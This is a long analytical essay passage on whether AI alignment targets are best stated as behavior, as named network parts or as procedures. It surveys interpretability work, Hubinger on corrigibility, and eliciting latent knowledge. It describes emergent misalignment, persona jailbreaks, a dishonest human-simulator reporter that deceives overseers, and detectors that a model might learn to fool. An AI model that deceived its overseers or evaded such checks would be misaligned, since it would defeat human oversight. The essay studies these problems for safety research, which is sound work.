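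No researcher seems to defend naming parts of a network as a general way to state alignment targets. The nearest proposal is to list every feature a network represents and check each one for danger. According to the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the idea appears in *Toy Models of Superposition* and in Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an informal note on the long-term hopes of interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the idea enumerative safety and describes it as probably unachievable with current techniques, because it requires a complete list and a correct interpretation of every item. Anthropic has published sketches of arguments that a future model is safe, one of which relies on interpretability, but describes them as hypothetical examples, not policy.

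Another forum essay, *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like “training on interp”*, comes close to this position. It argues that developers should use readings of a model's internals during training, because rewarding good outputs gives no assurance about the process that produces them. But it rejects the more direct plan of finding where a network represents its goals and replacing them with better ones, because recognizing an internal state is already hard and replacing goals this way would be much harder.

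Anyone making the general case for stating the target over named parts of a network has to assemble it from studies that read or change particular parts. These studies mostly treat the parts as evidence about behavior or as a means of changing it, rather than as a definition of alignment.

### Confirming which checkpoint is running

At this level, an examiner can publish a cryptographic hash of the checkpoint she tested, and anyone with access to the deployed weights can use it to check exactly whether they are the same. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a different file with that code. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, and an ordinary computer can hash it in minutes.

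The hash gives no information about what the checkpoint does. A tiny change to one weight produces a completely different hash but almost the same behavior. Reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, also changes the hash, even though the network still computes the same function. Requiring the hash to match a published value therefore accepts one file and rejects all its equivalents, and it is useful only if somebody has already found that file acceptable. The hash also doesn't cover the instructions, tools and software around the model, any of which can change what the system does.

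If a certain direction in the network carries a certain trait, the developer can learn something from it about how the model will act, but the evidence that it carries the trait is always incomplete.

### Finding, measuring and changing a direction

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that tracks how far a language model is acting as its usual helpful assistant rather than as some other character. They studied three openly available models with 27 to 70 billion weights. As such a model processes text, each layer updates a list of thousands of numbers, *h*, for every token.

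To find the direction, the researchers wrote prompts that told a model to play one of 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost. The model answered 240 questions as each character under five different prompts, for 1,200 answers per character, and also answered the questions as the default assistant. The researchers used a second model to check whether each answer fit the character, and discarded the answers that did not. They averaged *h* over the remaining answers for each character, then subtracted the average for all the characters from the average for the default assistant. They scaled the difference to length one to get the direction *v*.

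Measuring a direction takes one line of arithmetic. The projection of *h* on *v* is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. In a toy model with lists of two numbers, if *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (5, 0), the projection is 3. Subtracting 3 times *v* from *h* removes the direction, leaving (3.2, −2.4), which has a projection of zero.

Lu and colleagues kept their direction because it marks the behavior they wanted to preserve. They set a floor τ under the projection ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ with the rule *h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0). If τ is 5 in the toy model, the rule adds 2 times *v* to *h*, which raises the projection from 3 to 5. If the projection is already above 5, the rule changes nothing. They chose τ as the 25th percentile of projections over 912,000 sample answers, which is close to the average for the default assistant, and applied the rule at 8 of the 64 layers in one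 model and 16 of the 80 layers in another.

The floor cut harmful answers to 1,100 jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, emotional intelligence and following instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, and these did so by assigning the model a harmful character. The researchers compared many settings on the same tests before choosing the best, so the figure may somewhat overstate the effect.

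The floor is also one of the few requirements that a developer can guarantee. The software applies it at every token, so the projection in these layers never falls below τ on any input, including those that nobody has tested. But the floor does not guarantee harmless answers. The jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time against the unmodified models, so even after a 60% reduction at least a quarter of them would still work. The projection is also only a rough guide to danger. Lu and colleagues found that a model playing an angel and one playing a demon were about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

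### An internal warning before the tests fail

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that measuring part of a network can reveal what tests miss. The researchers, at OpenAI, studied fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. After fine-tuning on insecure code or bad car-repair advice, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. When a user needed money quickly, one such model suggested robbing a bank.

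To find the cause, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad fine-tuning. They then added each one to the original model's activations and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers without making the model incoherent. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team called it the toxic persona feature. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it in the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment.

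The team then fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment first appeared on the tests at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

By davidad's argument, a behavioral target over all trajectories already forbids any harm the 5% model would do, so a rule against the feature adds nothing to the target. The feature is still useful as a warning, because nobody can run every trajectory. Wang and colleagues also point out that their case was easy, because they already knew which misbehavior to look for, an automatic grader could recognize it, and the fine-tuning was too brief to change the model's representations much.

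### Circuits small enough to read

A direction summarizes a trait but does not show how the network uses it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make whole circuits readable by training small models on Python code with most weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

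The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a piece of text. For each task, an algorithm froze as many parts of the network as it could at their average values while the rest still did the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models of similar ability. The quotation mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and a later component copies the kind to the place where the text ends. Freezing only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, which suggests that no other part of the network could take over.

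Their interpretation of another circuit passed a harder test. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to make a mistake. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

Gao and colleagues' work on sparse models, in which most weights are zero, has come closest to a requirement on named parts that covers everything relevant to a behavior, but the behavior is closing a quotation mark. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the level of leading systems. They suggest training a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one on a narrow set of important situations, such as those involving deception,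 but have tried mirroring only on very simple tasks. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models. In general, though, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so a rule about a weight may affect more than its author intended.

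### Whether the named parts do the whole job

If adding a direction produces a behavior, the direction can cause that behavior. But a requirement that the direction be absent prevents the behavior only if removing the direction also removes the behavior. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested this for a habit of derailing in answers. Adding a direction produced the habit. Removing the same direction at all 80 layers reduced derailing from 21 of 50 cases to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. A model that met the requirement would therefore still derail in 10% to 18% of these cases.

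*The Pain Axis* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for a direction that makes models express distress when added. Removing it changed nothing noticeable in 24 of 25 models, though the paper advises caution about this result because the models showed no distress to begin with. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), switching off up to 200 neurons that appeared to handle the choice of language never made a model answer English prompts in Chinese. Adding one direction did so in Qwen3-4B, but the same approach failed at every layer of Gemma-3-4B. A requirement stated in terms of the neurons would have named the wrong parts, and one stated in terms of the direction could not have been carried over to Gemma-3-4B.

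The standard way of finding directions can also miss those that would produce a behavior. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared directions extracted from a model's activations with vectors trained to produce a behavior. Both methods added one vector per layer. Over 9 behaviors and 18 models, the trained vectors scored 0.68 and the best extracted ones 0.17, on a scale where zero means no change from the original model. The two were nearly equal for bullet points, but the extracted directions did nothing useful for answering in French or talking like a pirate. So extraction often missed a set of vectors that would have worked.

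The timing of an intervention matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied the same effect as OpenAI in a model with 14 billion weights. Before any bad fine-tuning, he extracted a subspace, a small set of directions taken together, rather than a single direction. Blocking this subspace throughout the fine-tuning reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Three attempts to edit the weights afterwards all failed. After the sharpest edit, the misalignment came back as readily as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the structure behind it re-formed inside the space the edit had cleared. The study covers only one model.

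Training a model directly to lower a reading can also fail in a way that resembles davidad's objection to detectors of bad internals. According to the essay on "training on interp", the easiest way for a network to lower the reading is to rotate its representation slightly, which leaves its behavior unchanged. The essay recommends using the reading as part of the reward in reinforcement learning instead, where training favors some of a model's attempts over others. Suppose an accurate detector flags 16 of 32 attempts as cheating. Nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty. According to the essay, this would probably fail against a superintelligent system that was working out how to fool the detector.

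### Two dictionaries of the same model

A requirement that names a feature also depends on the dictionary that contains it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close match in the other dictionary. Only 30% of 131,000 features were shared in Llama 3 8B, and 42% of 32,000 in the much smaller Pythia 160M. Many of the unmatched features had clear interpretations, so they were not simply noise.

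This is most damaging to enumerative safety. If two equally good runs produce different lists, neither list is complete, and a dangerous feature may be missing from the one the examiner reads. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up a network's activity rather than a complete list of what the network uses.

A requirement over one published direction is less of a problem, because the direction is a fixed list of numbers that anyone with the checkpoint can measure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the small model GPT-2 and found that most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. Masking the unstable features did little harm to the model's predictions. These features rarely recurred individually, but together they covered much the same subspace in every run,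 so a requirement could name the subspace instead of a single feature. However, these findings come from averages over ordinary text, and a feature that matters for safety might be active only in rare situations.

### Deriving the requirement again for each checkpoint

A requirement over named parts applies only to the checkpoint it was written for, and in a new model the old vector may not even have the right length. But the developer can repeat the search whenever the weights change. A change in the checkpoint's hash can trigger the new search, because it means the earlier measurements no longer count until someone has checked them.

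Small updates may not require repeating the whole search. The dictionary Wang and colleagues used came from GPT-4o's original training data, and it still worked on versions they had fine-tuned. Directions that Lu and colleagues took from two finished assistants also pushed the earlier, untuned versions of those models towards describing themselves as helpful professionals. Longer training could change a network more, and Wang and colleagues expect it might call for different tools.

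Starting again for a single direction takes a modest amount of compute. The method of Lu and colleagues requires about 330,000 generated answers, each judged by another model, and then a search for the right layers and floor. Any developer that can train the model can do this.

Feature dictionaries raise a subtler problem, because a developer can train a working dictionary on little data and find that it lacks the feature the target names. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens could reconstruct a network's activity nearly as well as the full one. But in one configuration on the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of its features strictly matched those of the full dictionary, and at 50 million tokens 29% did. Gerasimov and colleagues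 got more stable dictionaries by pooling features from several runs and keeping those that recurred most reliably, which multiplies the training compute by the number of runs.

Circuits take the most work to interpret. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of the three they interpreted by hand, in small models they had built to be easy to understand.

Each search for the new direction takes computation, and afterward somebody has to show again that the direction carries the old trait, by adding it, removing it and watching what the model does. These are behavioral tests on a sample of inputs, which limits what they can establish. The developer also needs a description of the trait that does not mention any particular vector, because otherwise there is no way to tell that the new direction corresponds to the old one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of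 interpretability for safety, calls it a largely untested assumption that understanding a network's mechanisms makes it safer, and recommends using interpretability methods alongside other safeguards.

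## The case for stating the target as a procedure

Several alignment researchers have argued that a developer who has to find a trait again in each new checkpoint should describe the procedure behind it rather than the behavior it produces. They hope this description will tell them more than a test record about how a model will behave in untested situations, and they hope to reuse the description for the next model.

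### A property that developers can train and verify

In his 2019 post on corrigibility, which inspired the stopping requirement, Hubinger begins by asking which property is easiest to train and verify while ensuring that every model that has it and earns a high average reward is safe. In a footnote, he weakens "every model" to every model that developers can find.

Many properties fail this standard. "Never causes harm" would guarantee safety, but an examiner cannot confirm it by inspecting the model. "Has fewer than a million weights" is easy to confirm but does not guarantee safety. Hubinger concluded that a usable property has to be mechanistic, meaning it concerns how the model works. In his view, people can verify a mechanistic property by inspecting the model, but they can verify a behavioral one only by testing every input. That is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary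 of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>4,699</sup> prompts of 1,000 tokens.

Hubinger applied the standard to different ideas of corrigibility. One of these, act-based corrigibility, comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It describes a system that respects people's short-term preferences, including their preferences about how to modify it. Christiano argued that such a system would help make itself easier to correct, because people generally want a system they can correct. Hubinger liked the property but saw no way for an overseer to verify it as stated.

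Hubinger's mechanistic version is a learned planner whose objective points to the planner's own information about what people want. If the pointer is slightly off, the planner pursues something slightly different. Hubinger hoped to reduce this danger by pointing only at short-term preferences and giving the planner a standing belief that people know those preferences better than it does. The planner would then have a reason to accept corrections. A commenter replied that people can be wrong about which resources matter or whether they are still in control, so a system that serves their short-term preferences may not serve their long-term goals.

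Indifference corrigibility means that the system does not care whether people modify it or shut it down. Hubinger described this mechanistically by assuming a learned planner that uses a world model to predict the results of its plans. The planner is indifferent if its search does not optimize through one part of that model. He compared this to a stop gradient, which makes machine-learning software treat one quantity as a constant while training adjusts everything else. The planner can still predict whether a stop request will come, but it does not choose plans to change that prediction. The toy planner that held *p* at 0.5 for every plan had a crude version of this restriction.

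Hubinger suggested that such planners could be common enough for training to find, because any agent with preferences about the world needs something similar. The agent corrects its world model to match the world but does not change the world to match its model, just as a hiker who finds a path missing from her map draws it in rather than blocking the path. This argument makes the claim plausible, but Hubinger offered no experiment. One commenter still thought indifference to a stop button would be fragile and rare. Hubinger tended to agree and hoped to find more natural forms of it.

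Verifying the stop gradient would not be enough, because an indifferent planner might search for a second program to do part of its work and choose one that isn't indifferent. Hubinger proposed also verifying that the planner imposes the same restriction on anything it produces.

Indifference also does not make a system safe in other respects. Hubinger proposed using indifference to make a model myopic, so that it considers only how best to answer the current question. A myopic model has nothing to gain from cooperating now in order to defect later. In his example, a model learns to imitate a person who can consult it. If the model cared about future rounds, it might return a blank answer, because a person who gets no help is easier to predict. A commenter pointed out that a myopic system could still do harm, since one that cares only about the next second might use up the world's resources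 in half a second if that helped.

### Honesty as a procedure

The alignment researcher Mark Xu applied the same distinction to honesty in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*. A person is behaviorally honest if she tends to tell the truth, and mechanistically honest if she values telling the truth. In Xu's parallel from computing, an algorithm has linear running time in the behavioral sense if its time tends to grow in proportion to the length of the input, and in the mechanistic sense if someone can prove that it always does.

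A common method for finding the median of a list is fast on most inputs but very slow on some. It takes the first number, splits the others into smaller and larger ones, and continues with whichever part contains the median. On shuffled lists of 1,000 numbers it makes about 3,300 comparisons on average, and the average grows roughly in proportion to the list's length. On a list of 1,000 numbers that is already in order, it discards only one number at a time and makes about 375,000 comparisons. Tests on shuffled lists would almost never reveal this, but anyone who reads the steps can work it out.

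Shimi disagreed in a comment, arguing that Xu's behavioral version is just average running time and that complexity theory deals only with behavior. He was right that a worst-case bound is a claim about running time on every input. But people usually establish the bound by reading the algorithm's steps, so the example is about how people learn a fact about behavior.

Shimi made a similar point about Xu's example of two programs that solve mazes, one by good heuristics and one by depth-first search, which explores each path to its end before backing up. He wrote that the two programs would behave identically only in the mazes used for training or testing. If the heuristic is to keep one hand on the wall, for example, the program always reaches the exit in a maze whose walls all connect. If it starts beside a free-standing wall, it circles that wall forever, while a program that searches depth-first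 and marks where it has been still gets out.

A procedure has more to offer in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), because people cannot judge the right answer in the cases that matter. The setting is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the later footage. A search then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these sequences may look good only because they tamper with the camera, and the predictor must account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

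Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The *direct translator* works from the predictor's representation of the diamond. If the predictor represents what is at each position in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the footage would believe, and gives that answer. Both correctly report a theft that is obvious in the footage. If a thief tampers with the camera so well that nobody could tell, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

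Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. If labelers misjudge five of 10,000 cases, the direct translator disagrees with five labels, while the human simulator reproduces the errors and matches every label.

By davidad's standard, a behavioral target could still separate the two reporters, since they give different answers in some situations. But to state that target, the developer would have to know the right answers in those situations, which are the ones that fool people. Describing the direct translator lets her specify which reporter she wants without knowing what it will report. This is the best reason in this literature for stating a target as a procedure.

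Describing the reporter does not show how to train it. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would favor the direct translator, but found a counterexample to each one they tried. They considered penalizing slow reporters, but translation takes longer as the predictor grows, while simulating a person doesn't, so a dishonest reporter would be faster if the predictor were large enough. They also considered rewarding reporters that read early parts of the predictor's computation, before it has computed the footage. But a thief might disable the camera first and steal the diamond later. What people will believe is then predictable as soon as the camera fails, even if the theft is still uncertain, so a dishonest reporter could answer early too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* later added a counterexample to rewarding more variable answers, in which a reporter uses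 the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the stories consistent with the footage.

Christiano and colleagues thought that checking a reporter's answers for consistency across many situations might still make honesty the strategy that needs less computation. But they could describe the honest reporter exactly only because they had stipulated how the predictor works. In their test case, it reasons with a Bayes net, a network whose arrows show which variables depend on which. They expected real models to be messier, and listed defining "honesty" among the problems they were not trying to solve. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

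Later work moved away from specifying the honest reporter's procedure. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) searches for patterns in a network's activity that track the truth even when its output is misleading. Xu turned to mechanistic anomaly detection, which he discussed with Filan (2023). This approach aims to detect unusual events inside a network, in the hope that they give warning before a system acts against its overseers. It requires defining an unusual mechanism rather than a good one, and Xu has worked on the mathematics needed for it.

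Hubinger has continued to work on honesty as a relation between a model's statements and its beliefs. He co-authored *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which tested methods on models that generate statements they believe to be false. The best methods were further training on general anti-deception data and prompts that encourage honesty. Neither requires reading the model's beliefs, so developers can still use ordinary behavioral training to pursue a target that mentions beliefs.

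### Choosing the procedure before training

In 2021 Hubinger made mechanistic description a general way of evaluating plans for building AI. A training goal describes the model a developer hopes to get and explains why any model of that kind would be safe and do its task well. A training rationale explains why training would produce such a model. It has to show that the goal is compatible with the constraints of training, such as fitting the data, and that something favors this model over others that also fit it.

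One of his examples is a network that recognizes cats. The training goal might be a network that uses the same visual cues as people, which would be safe because those cues don't involve planning. A network that pursued correct classification as an aim could score just as well on the training images without meeting that goal. Later research found that image classifiers rely on different cues from people, so the hope behind the goal was partly wrong. A developer who had asked only for accuracy would have had no reason to notice the difference in cues.

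Applying Marr's levels can reveal that an alignment plan specifies no procedure. A later writer used them to examine a proposal to train AI systems together in environments that reward cooperation. He found vague arguments that the systems would act cooperatively, but no account of an internal algorithm that would make them keep cooperating in new environments.

Hubinger defended describing a model's internals in a 2021 interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan. He imagined training a model on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then running it on larger mazes with the arrow somewhere else. A model that learned to find the exit and a model that learned to find the arrow would behave identically in training but go to different places in the larger mazes. Training favors one of them because of its inductive biases, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that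 perform equally well. Hubinger thought one such bias was toward simplicity, and that people need to know what a model looks like inside to judge how simple it is.

Filan pointed out that gradient descent, the standard training method, mostly selects for behavior, and that people understood little about the internals of neural networks. He suggested it might therefore be easier to predict that training will produce something that behaves like an optimizer. Hubinger agreed that machine learning focuses heavily on behavior, but he considered that a problem and wanted ways to train directly for internal properties.

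In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a more direct intervention, which he called retargeting the search. He assumed that a trained system will contain a general-purpose search and a concept close to what the developer wants it to pursue. With good enough interpretability tools, the developer could find both and make that concept the goal of the search. In Hubinger's arrow-seeking model, the developer would replace "arrow" with "exit" and leave the route-finding unchanged. If this worked, it would eliminate the problem of a learned planner with the wrong objective, because the developer would set the objective.

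A commenter doubted that powerful systems work this way. A system might compare ten plans or a million, but most of the work could be in generating good plans, and changing the criterion for choosing among them would not change which plans it generates. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, those heuristics and its endgame tables would be useless. Retargeted systems might therefore lose out to systems whose heuristics suit their goals.

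Wentworth replied that general methods can produce heuristics for new goals. For example, ignoring a maze's walls gives an easier problem, and its solution, the straight-line distance to the target, can help guide a search of the real maze. This heuristic works for any target in the maze. His follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), describes general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a broad range and returns a plan for it. A route planner asked for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can call itself to find one to Sacramento. When asked how retargeting would affect such calls, Wentworth said he would change only the outermost goal and let the system keep setting subgoals.

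Wentworth expected that developers would need to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a misaligned system could form. He would not rely on the method for a superintelligence, because a slight error in the chosen goal could be disastrous. He guessed that a system's internal concepts would express "what the user intends" more easily than "human values".

### The compromise argument

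These proposals suggest a compromise between targets about behavior and targets about named parts, but nobody seems to have published it as a single argument.

1. Tests on some inputs leave open what a system will do on others.
2. A description of particular neurons, directions or circuits applies to only one model.
3. A procedure settles what a system does on new inputs but leaves open which parts carry it out.
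4. People can check whether a system follows a procedure.

On this argument, a developer should state the target as a procedure. Hubinger made the claims about testing and checking. The claim about circuits generalizes from the difficulty of transferring directions and features between models. The claim about new inputs follows from Marr's scheme.

Hubinger's mazes show that testing a model on some inputs doesn't establish how it will behave on others. But his 2019 claim that people can verify a behavioral property only by testing every input is too strong, as the heater's certificate shows. The tools that prove such properties of neural networks use the weights in their calculations but don't require knowing what the weights represent. Such proofs are not currently feasible for large models in open-ended settings. That is a practical reason to look at the procedure, but it doesn't apply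 to every behavioral target.

A developer could also take Shimi's position, which is to set a behavioral target and check it partly by looking inside the system. davidad and Hubinger disagree partly about what a target is for. davidad wants it to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones, and behavior does that. Hubinger wants a property that people can also train for and verify, so for him the available evidence limits which properties are worth choosing.

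The claim that a circuit description applies to one model is largely right, but the wording of a target can be more portable than the mechanism that satisfies it. The wording "answer from the predictor's own representation of the diamond" fits many predictors, while the direct translator that satisfies it fits only one. Christiano and colleagues imagined that the translator might work by testing whether the 38th and 187th variables in the predictor are equal, so changing the predictor could make its answers gibberish. The human simulator, which is dishonest, needs only the footage and could work with many predictors. They considered penalizing reporters that work with many predictors, but a dishonest reporter could memorize one predictor and talk nonsense about all the others.

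A complete procedure settles behavior on new inputs by definition, but for a modern AI system it would be about as long as the code and weights. Any practical target describes only part of the procedure, and the rest may still allow harm. The policy in davidad's example, which removes the oxygen by mistake, would meet a requirement that covered only its goal.

Rules that forbid a procedure are especially weak. *Confucianism in AI Alignment* considers a training process that somehow prevents learned planners from forming. Training would still select for whatever bad behavior a malicious planner would have used to get a high score, and a collection of heuristics could produce that behavior. Such a ban fails Hubinger's own standard, because models that satisfy it may not be safe.

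A partial description of a procedure can be enough. "Explore every path, marking where you have been, until you find the exit" does not specify whether to try left or right first. Two programs that follow it may take different routes, but both will leave any finite maze that has a reachable exit. A partial description is enough if every way of filling in the rest gives an acceptable result.

The claim that people can check a procedure faces the difficulty Filan raised. Hubinger writes of "just" inspecting the model, but that requires interpreting its weights, which takes work. The terms of a requirement may also be unclear. *Searching for Search* points out that researchers have clear examples of search but no good account of the wider class, and little idea which algorithms neural networks will learn. An examiner who confirms her interpretation by running the network on sample inputs still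 has to show that it holds on other inputs.

The argument is therefore strongest when people cannot recognize good behavior themselves, as with the diamond, and when a short description of the procedure is enough to rule out the harm. It does not show that every alignment target is best stated as a procedure.

### How much of the procedure to state

How much a developer should specify is a separate question. She could state only the information the system uses, the variables and how they depend on one another, or every step. Chandaria and colleagues' idea of a critical level suggests stating only enough to rule out unacceptable systems.

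The philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed in 1986 a "level 1.5" between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels, which specifies the information a system draws on but not the steps that use it. For the vault, a level 1.5 requirement might be that the reporter draws on the predictor's information about where the diamond is. The human simulator fails this requirement because it uses only the footage and what people would conclude from it. But a reporter passes if it looks up the diamond's location in order to lie about it. A looser requirement, that the answers depend on the predictor's internal state, would also admit the reporter that uses that state as a random seed.

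A requirement on variables and dependencies can exclude these reporters. Let *D* be the predictor's representation of the diamond's location, and let *V* be its prediction of the footage. The reporter must answer "yes" exactly when *D* places the diamond inside the vault, and its answer must not change with *V* when *D* stays the same. A liar violates the first part. The human simulator violates the second, because its answer changes with the predicted footage. The requirement also suggests a check, in which *D* is changed while *V* is held fixed, then *V* is changed while *D* is held fixed, to see how the answer responds. Because the requirement does not refer to particular neurons, it can apply to any predictor that represents the diamond's location.

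The most detailed requirement would list every step, such as searching the positions from left to right and stopping at the diamond. This is too much detail for a requirement of honesty, because a reporter that checked all positions at once would fail it despite being just as honest. That level of detail might be right for a limit on running time, because the order in which a program examines items can determine whether it makes 3,300 comparisons or 375,000.

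Hubinger generally wanted training goals to be as specific as possible, but he did not think precision alone made a goal easier to reach. He put more weight on whether training would naturally find such a model, whether the goal corresponds to features people know how to look for, and whether it breaks into pieces that people can check separately. The requirement on *D* and *V* does well on the last criterion, since someone can test each dependency separately. But Christiano and colleagues could not show that training would naturally find a model that meets the requirement.

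Sometimes a developer can require even less. Hubinger suggested looking for a precursor, a feature that bad behavior needs and that is easier to detect. For example, a system that deceives its overseers now for a later advantage must plan ahead. A developer might check that the system's planning horizon is too short for that, without describing deception. The check depends on the claim that deception requires a longer horizon, and it doesn't exclude other kinds of harm, as the objection about a myopic system with a half-second plan shows.

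### The algorithmic level in cognitive science

Cognitive scientists have long faced a similar choice of level. In *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, Love (2015) argued for the middle level, the algorithmic one, partly because theories at the computational level have too few constraints. Many researchers assume that people respond optimally given some goal and environment, and when a prediction fails, they can change the assumed goal or environment until the theory fits. Love also argued that theories about the brain alone are not enough. Even a perfect record of every neuron's activity would not show how to teach a class or treat depression, because the researcher would still need a theory of the mental processes involved.

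An algorithmic model specifies representations and steps, so researchers can compare it with behavior, brain activity and theories of what would be optimal. Love gives the example of category-learning experiments in which most items follow a rule and a few are exceptions. People make more errors on the exceptions while learning but recognize them better afterwards. Love and his colleagues fitted a model called SUSTAIN, which groups items into clusters, to people's choices. The fitted model gave them a measure of recognition and of error correction on each trial.

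Activity in the medial temporal lobes, brain regions involved in memory, tracked the model's measure of recognition when an item appeared and its measure of error correction when feedback came. A standard comparison of brain activity for rule-following and exceptional items found no significant difference, so the model helped the researchers find a pattern they would otherwise have missed.

The model also made predictions about new groups of people. Love and Todd Gureckis linked its ability to form new clusters to a brain circuit that includes these regions. Reducing that ability in the model reproduced how some groups performed on certain tasks, and the model later correctly predicted effects of aging. These results support the claim that a procedure can yield predictions about conditions nobody has tested. But researchers still had to test the predictions, and Love did not claim that one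 change could explain every difference between groups.

Brain data can also help choose between procedures that behavior does not distinguish. For decades, researchers have debated whether people categorize an item by comparing it with remembered examples or with an average of the category. Both kinds of model fit people's choices very well in a classic task. Mack, Preston and Love measured how well brain activity predicted changes in each model's internal state, and the model based on remembered examples did better. This comparison assumes that a good account of the mental process should match changes in the brain, and it can only rank models already proposed.

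Love wanted to explain the procedure that people already use, while an alignment researcher wants to say which procedure a system ought to use. The algorithmic level may be the best place to gather evidence about human procedures without being the best place to state a requirement for a system. Love also doubted that the three levels should remain separate, because comparing models with brain activity blurs the line between algorithm and implementation. He suggested that Marr's levels might no longer be useful, except for helping researchers make clear what they are contributing and which evidence bears on it.

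## The case for using several levels, or none of them

Love doubts that the levels should stay separate, which suggests two alternatives to choosing one. A developer can use several levels at once, if each supplies something the others lack. Or, if the levels are too hard to tell apart, she can describe the property she wants in ordinary words without saying which level it belongs to. The specifications that AI companies publish mostly do not name a level, though the companies do not present this as a view about Marr.

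### Combining levels

Ku and colleagues treat the levels as complementary parts of one investigation. Researchers can begin with the ideal solution to a task. Where a model departs from it, they look for an explanation in the model's representations and steps, and then look for the parts that carry those out. For example, the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't must add up to 1. GPT-4's estimates systematically break rules of this kind, in a pattern that resembles human errors, but the rules alone don't explain why.

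A tester can also use errors to decide what to test next. Models that handle both images and text can easily find an object that stands out from everything around it. They do worse in crowded pictures when only a combination of features, such as color and shape, sets the object apart. They also mix features up, much as a person who glances at a red square and a blue circle may remember a red circle. Ku and colleagues infer that the models process many items at once and reuse the same representations for different objects. A tester who accepts this inference can expect more failures in pictures whose objects share many features.

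A single kind of test can be misleading. When researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether women are poor at management, it warned against stereotyping. When they asked it to match a list of words with the names Julia and Ben, it often paired Julia with "home" and "wedding" and Ben with "office" and "salary". A developer who wanted a model free of stereotypes and asked only direct questions would have judged GPT-4 acceptable. The matching test still measures behavior, but psychologists designed the original version to detect associations that people don't report.

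A developer could combine levels by requiring both good behavior and a good procedure. She could also require only good behavior and treat what she finds inside the system as evidence about how it will behave in situations she has not tested. Shimi takes the second approach. If a system's planner gives slight credit for avoiding a stop request but the system never acts on it, she would reject the system under the first policy, while under the second she would have a reason to investigate.

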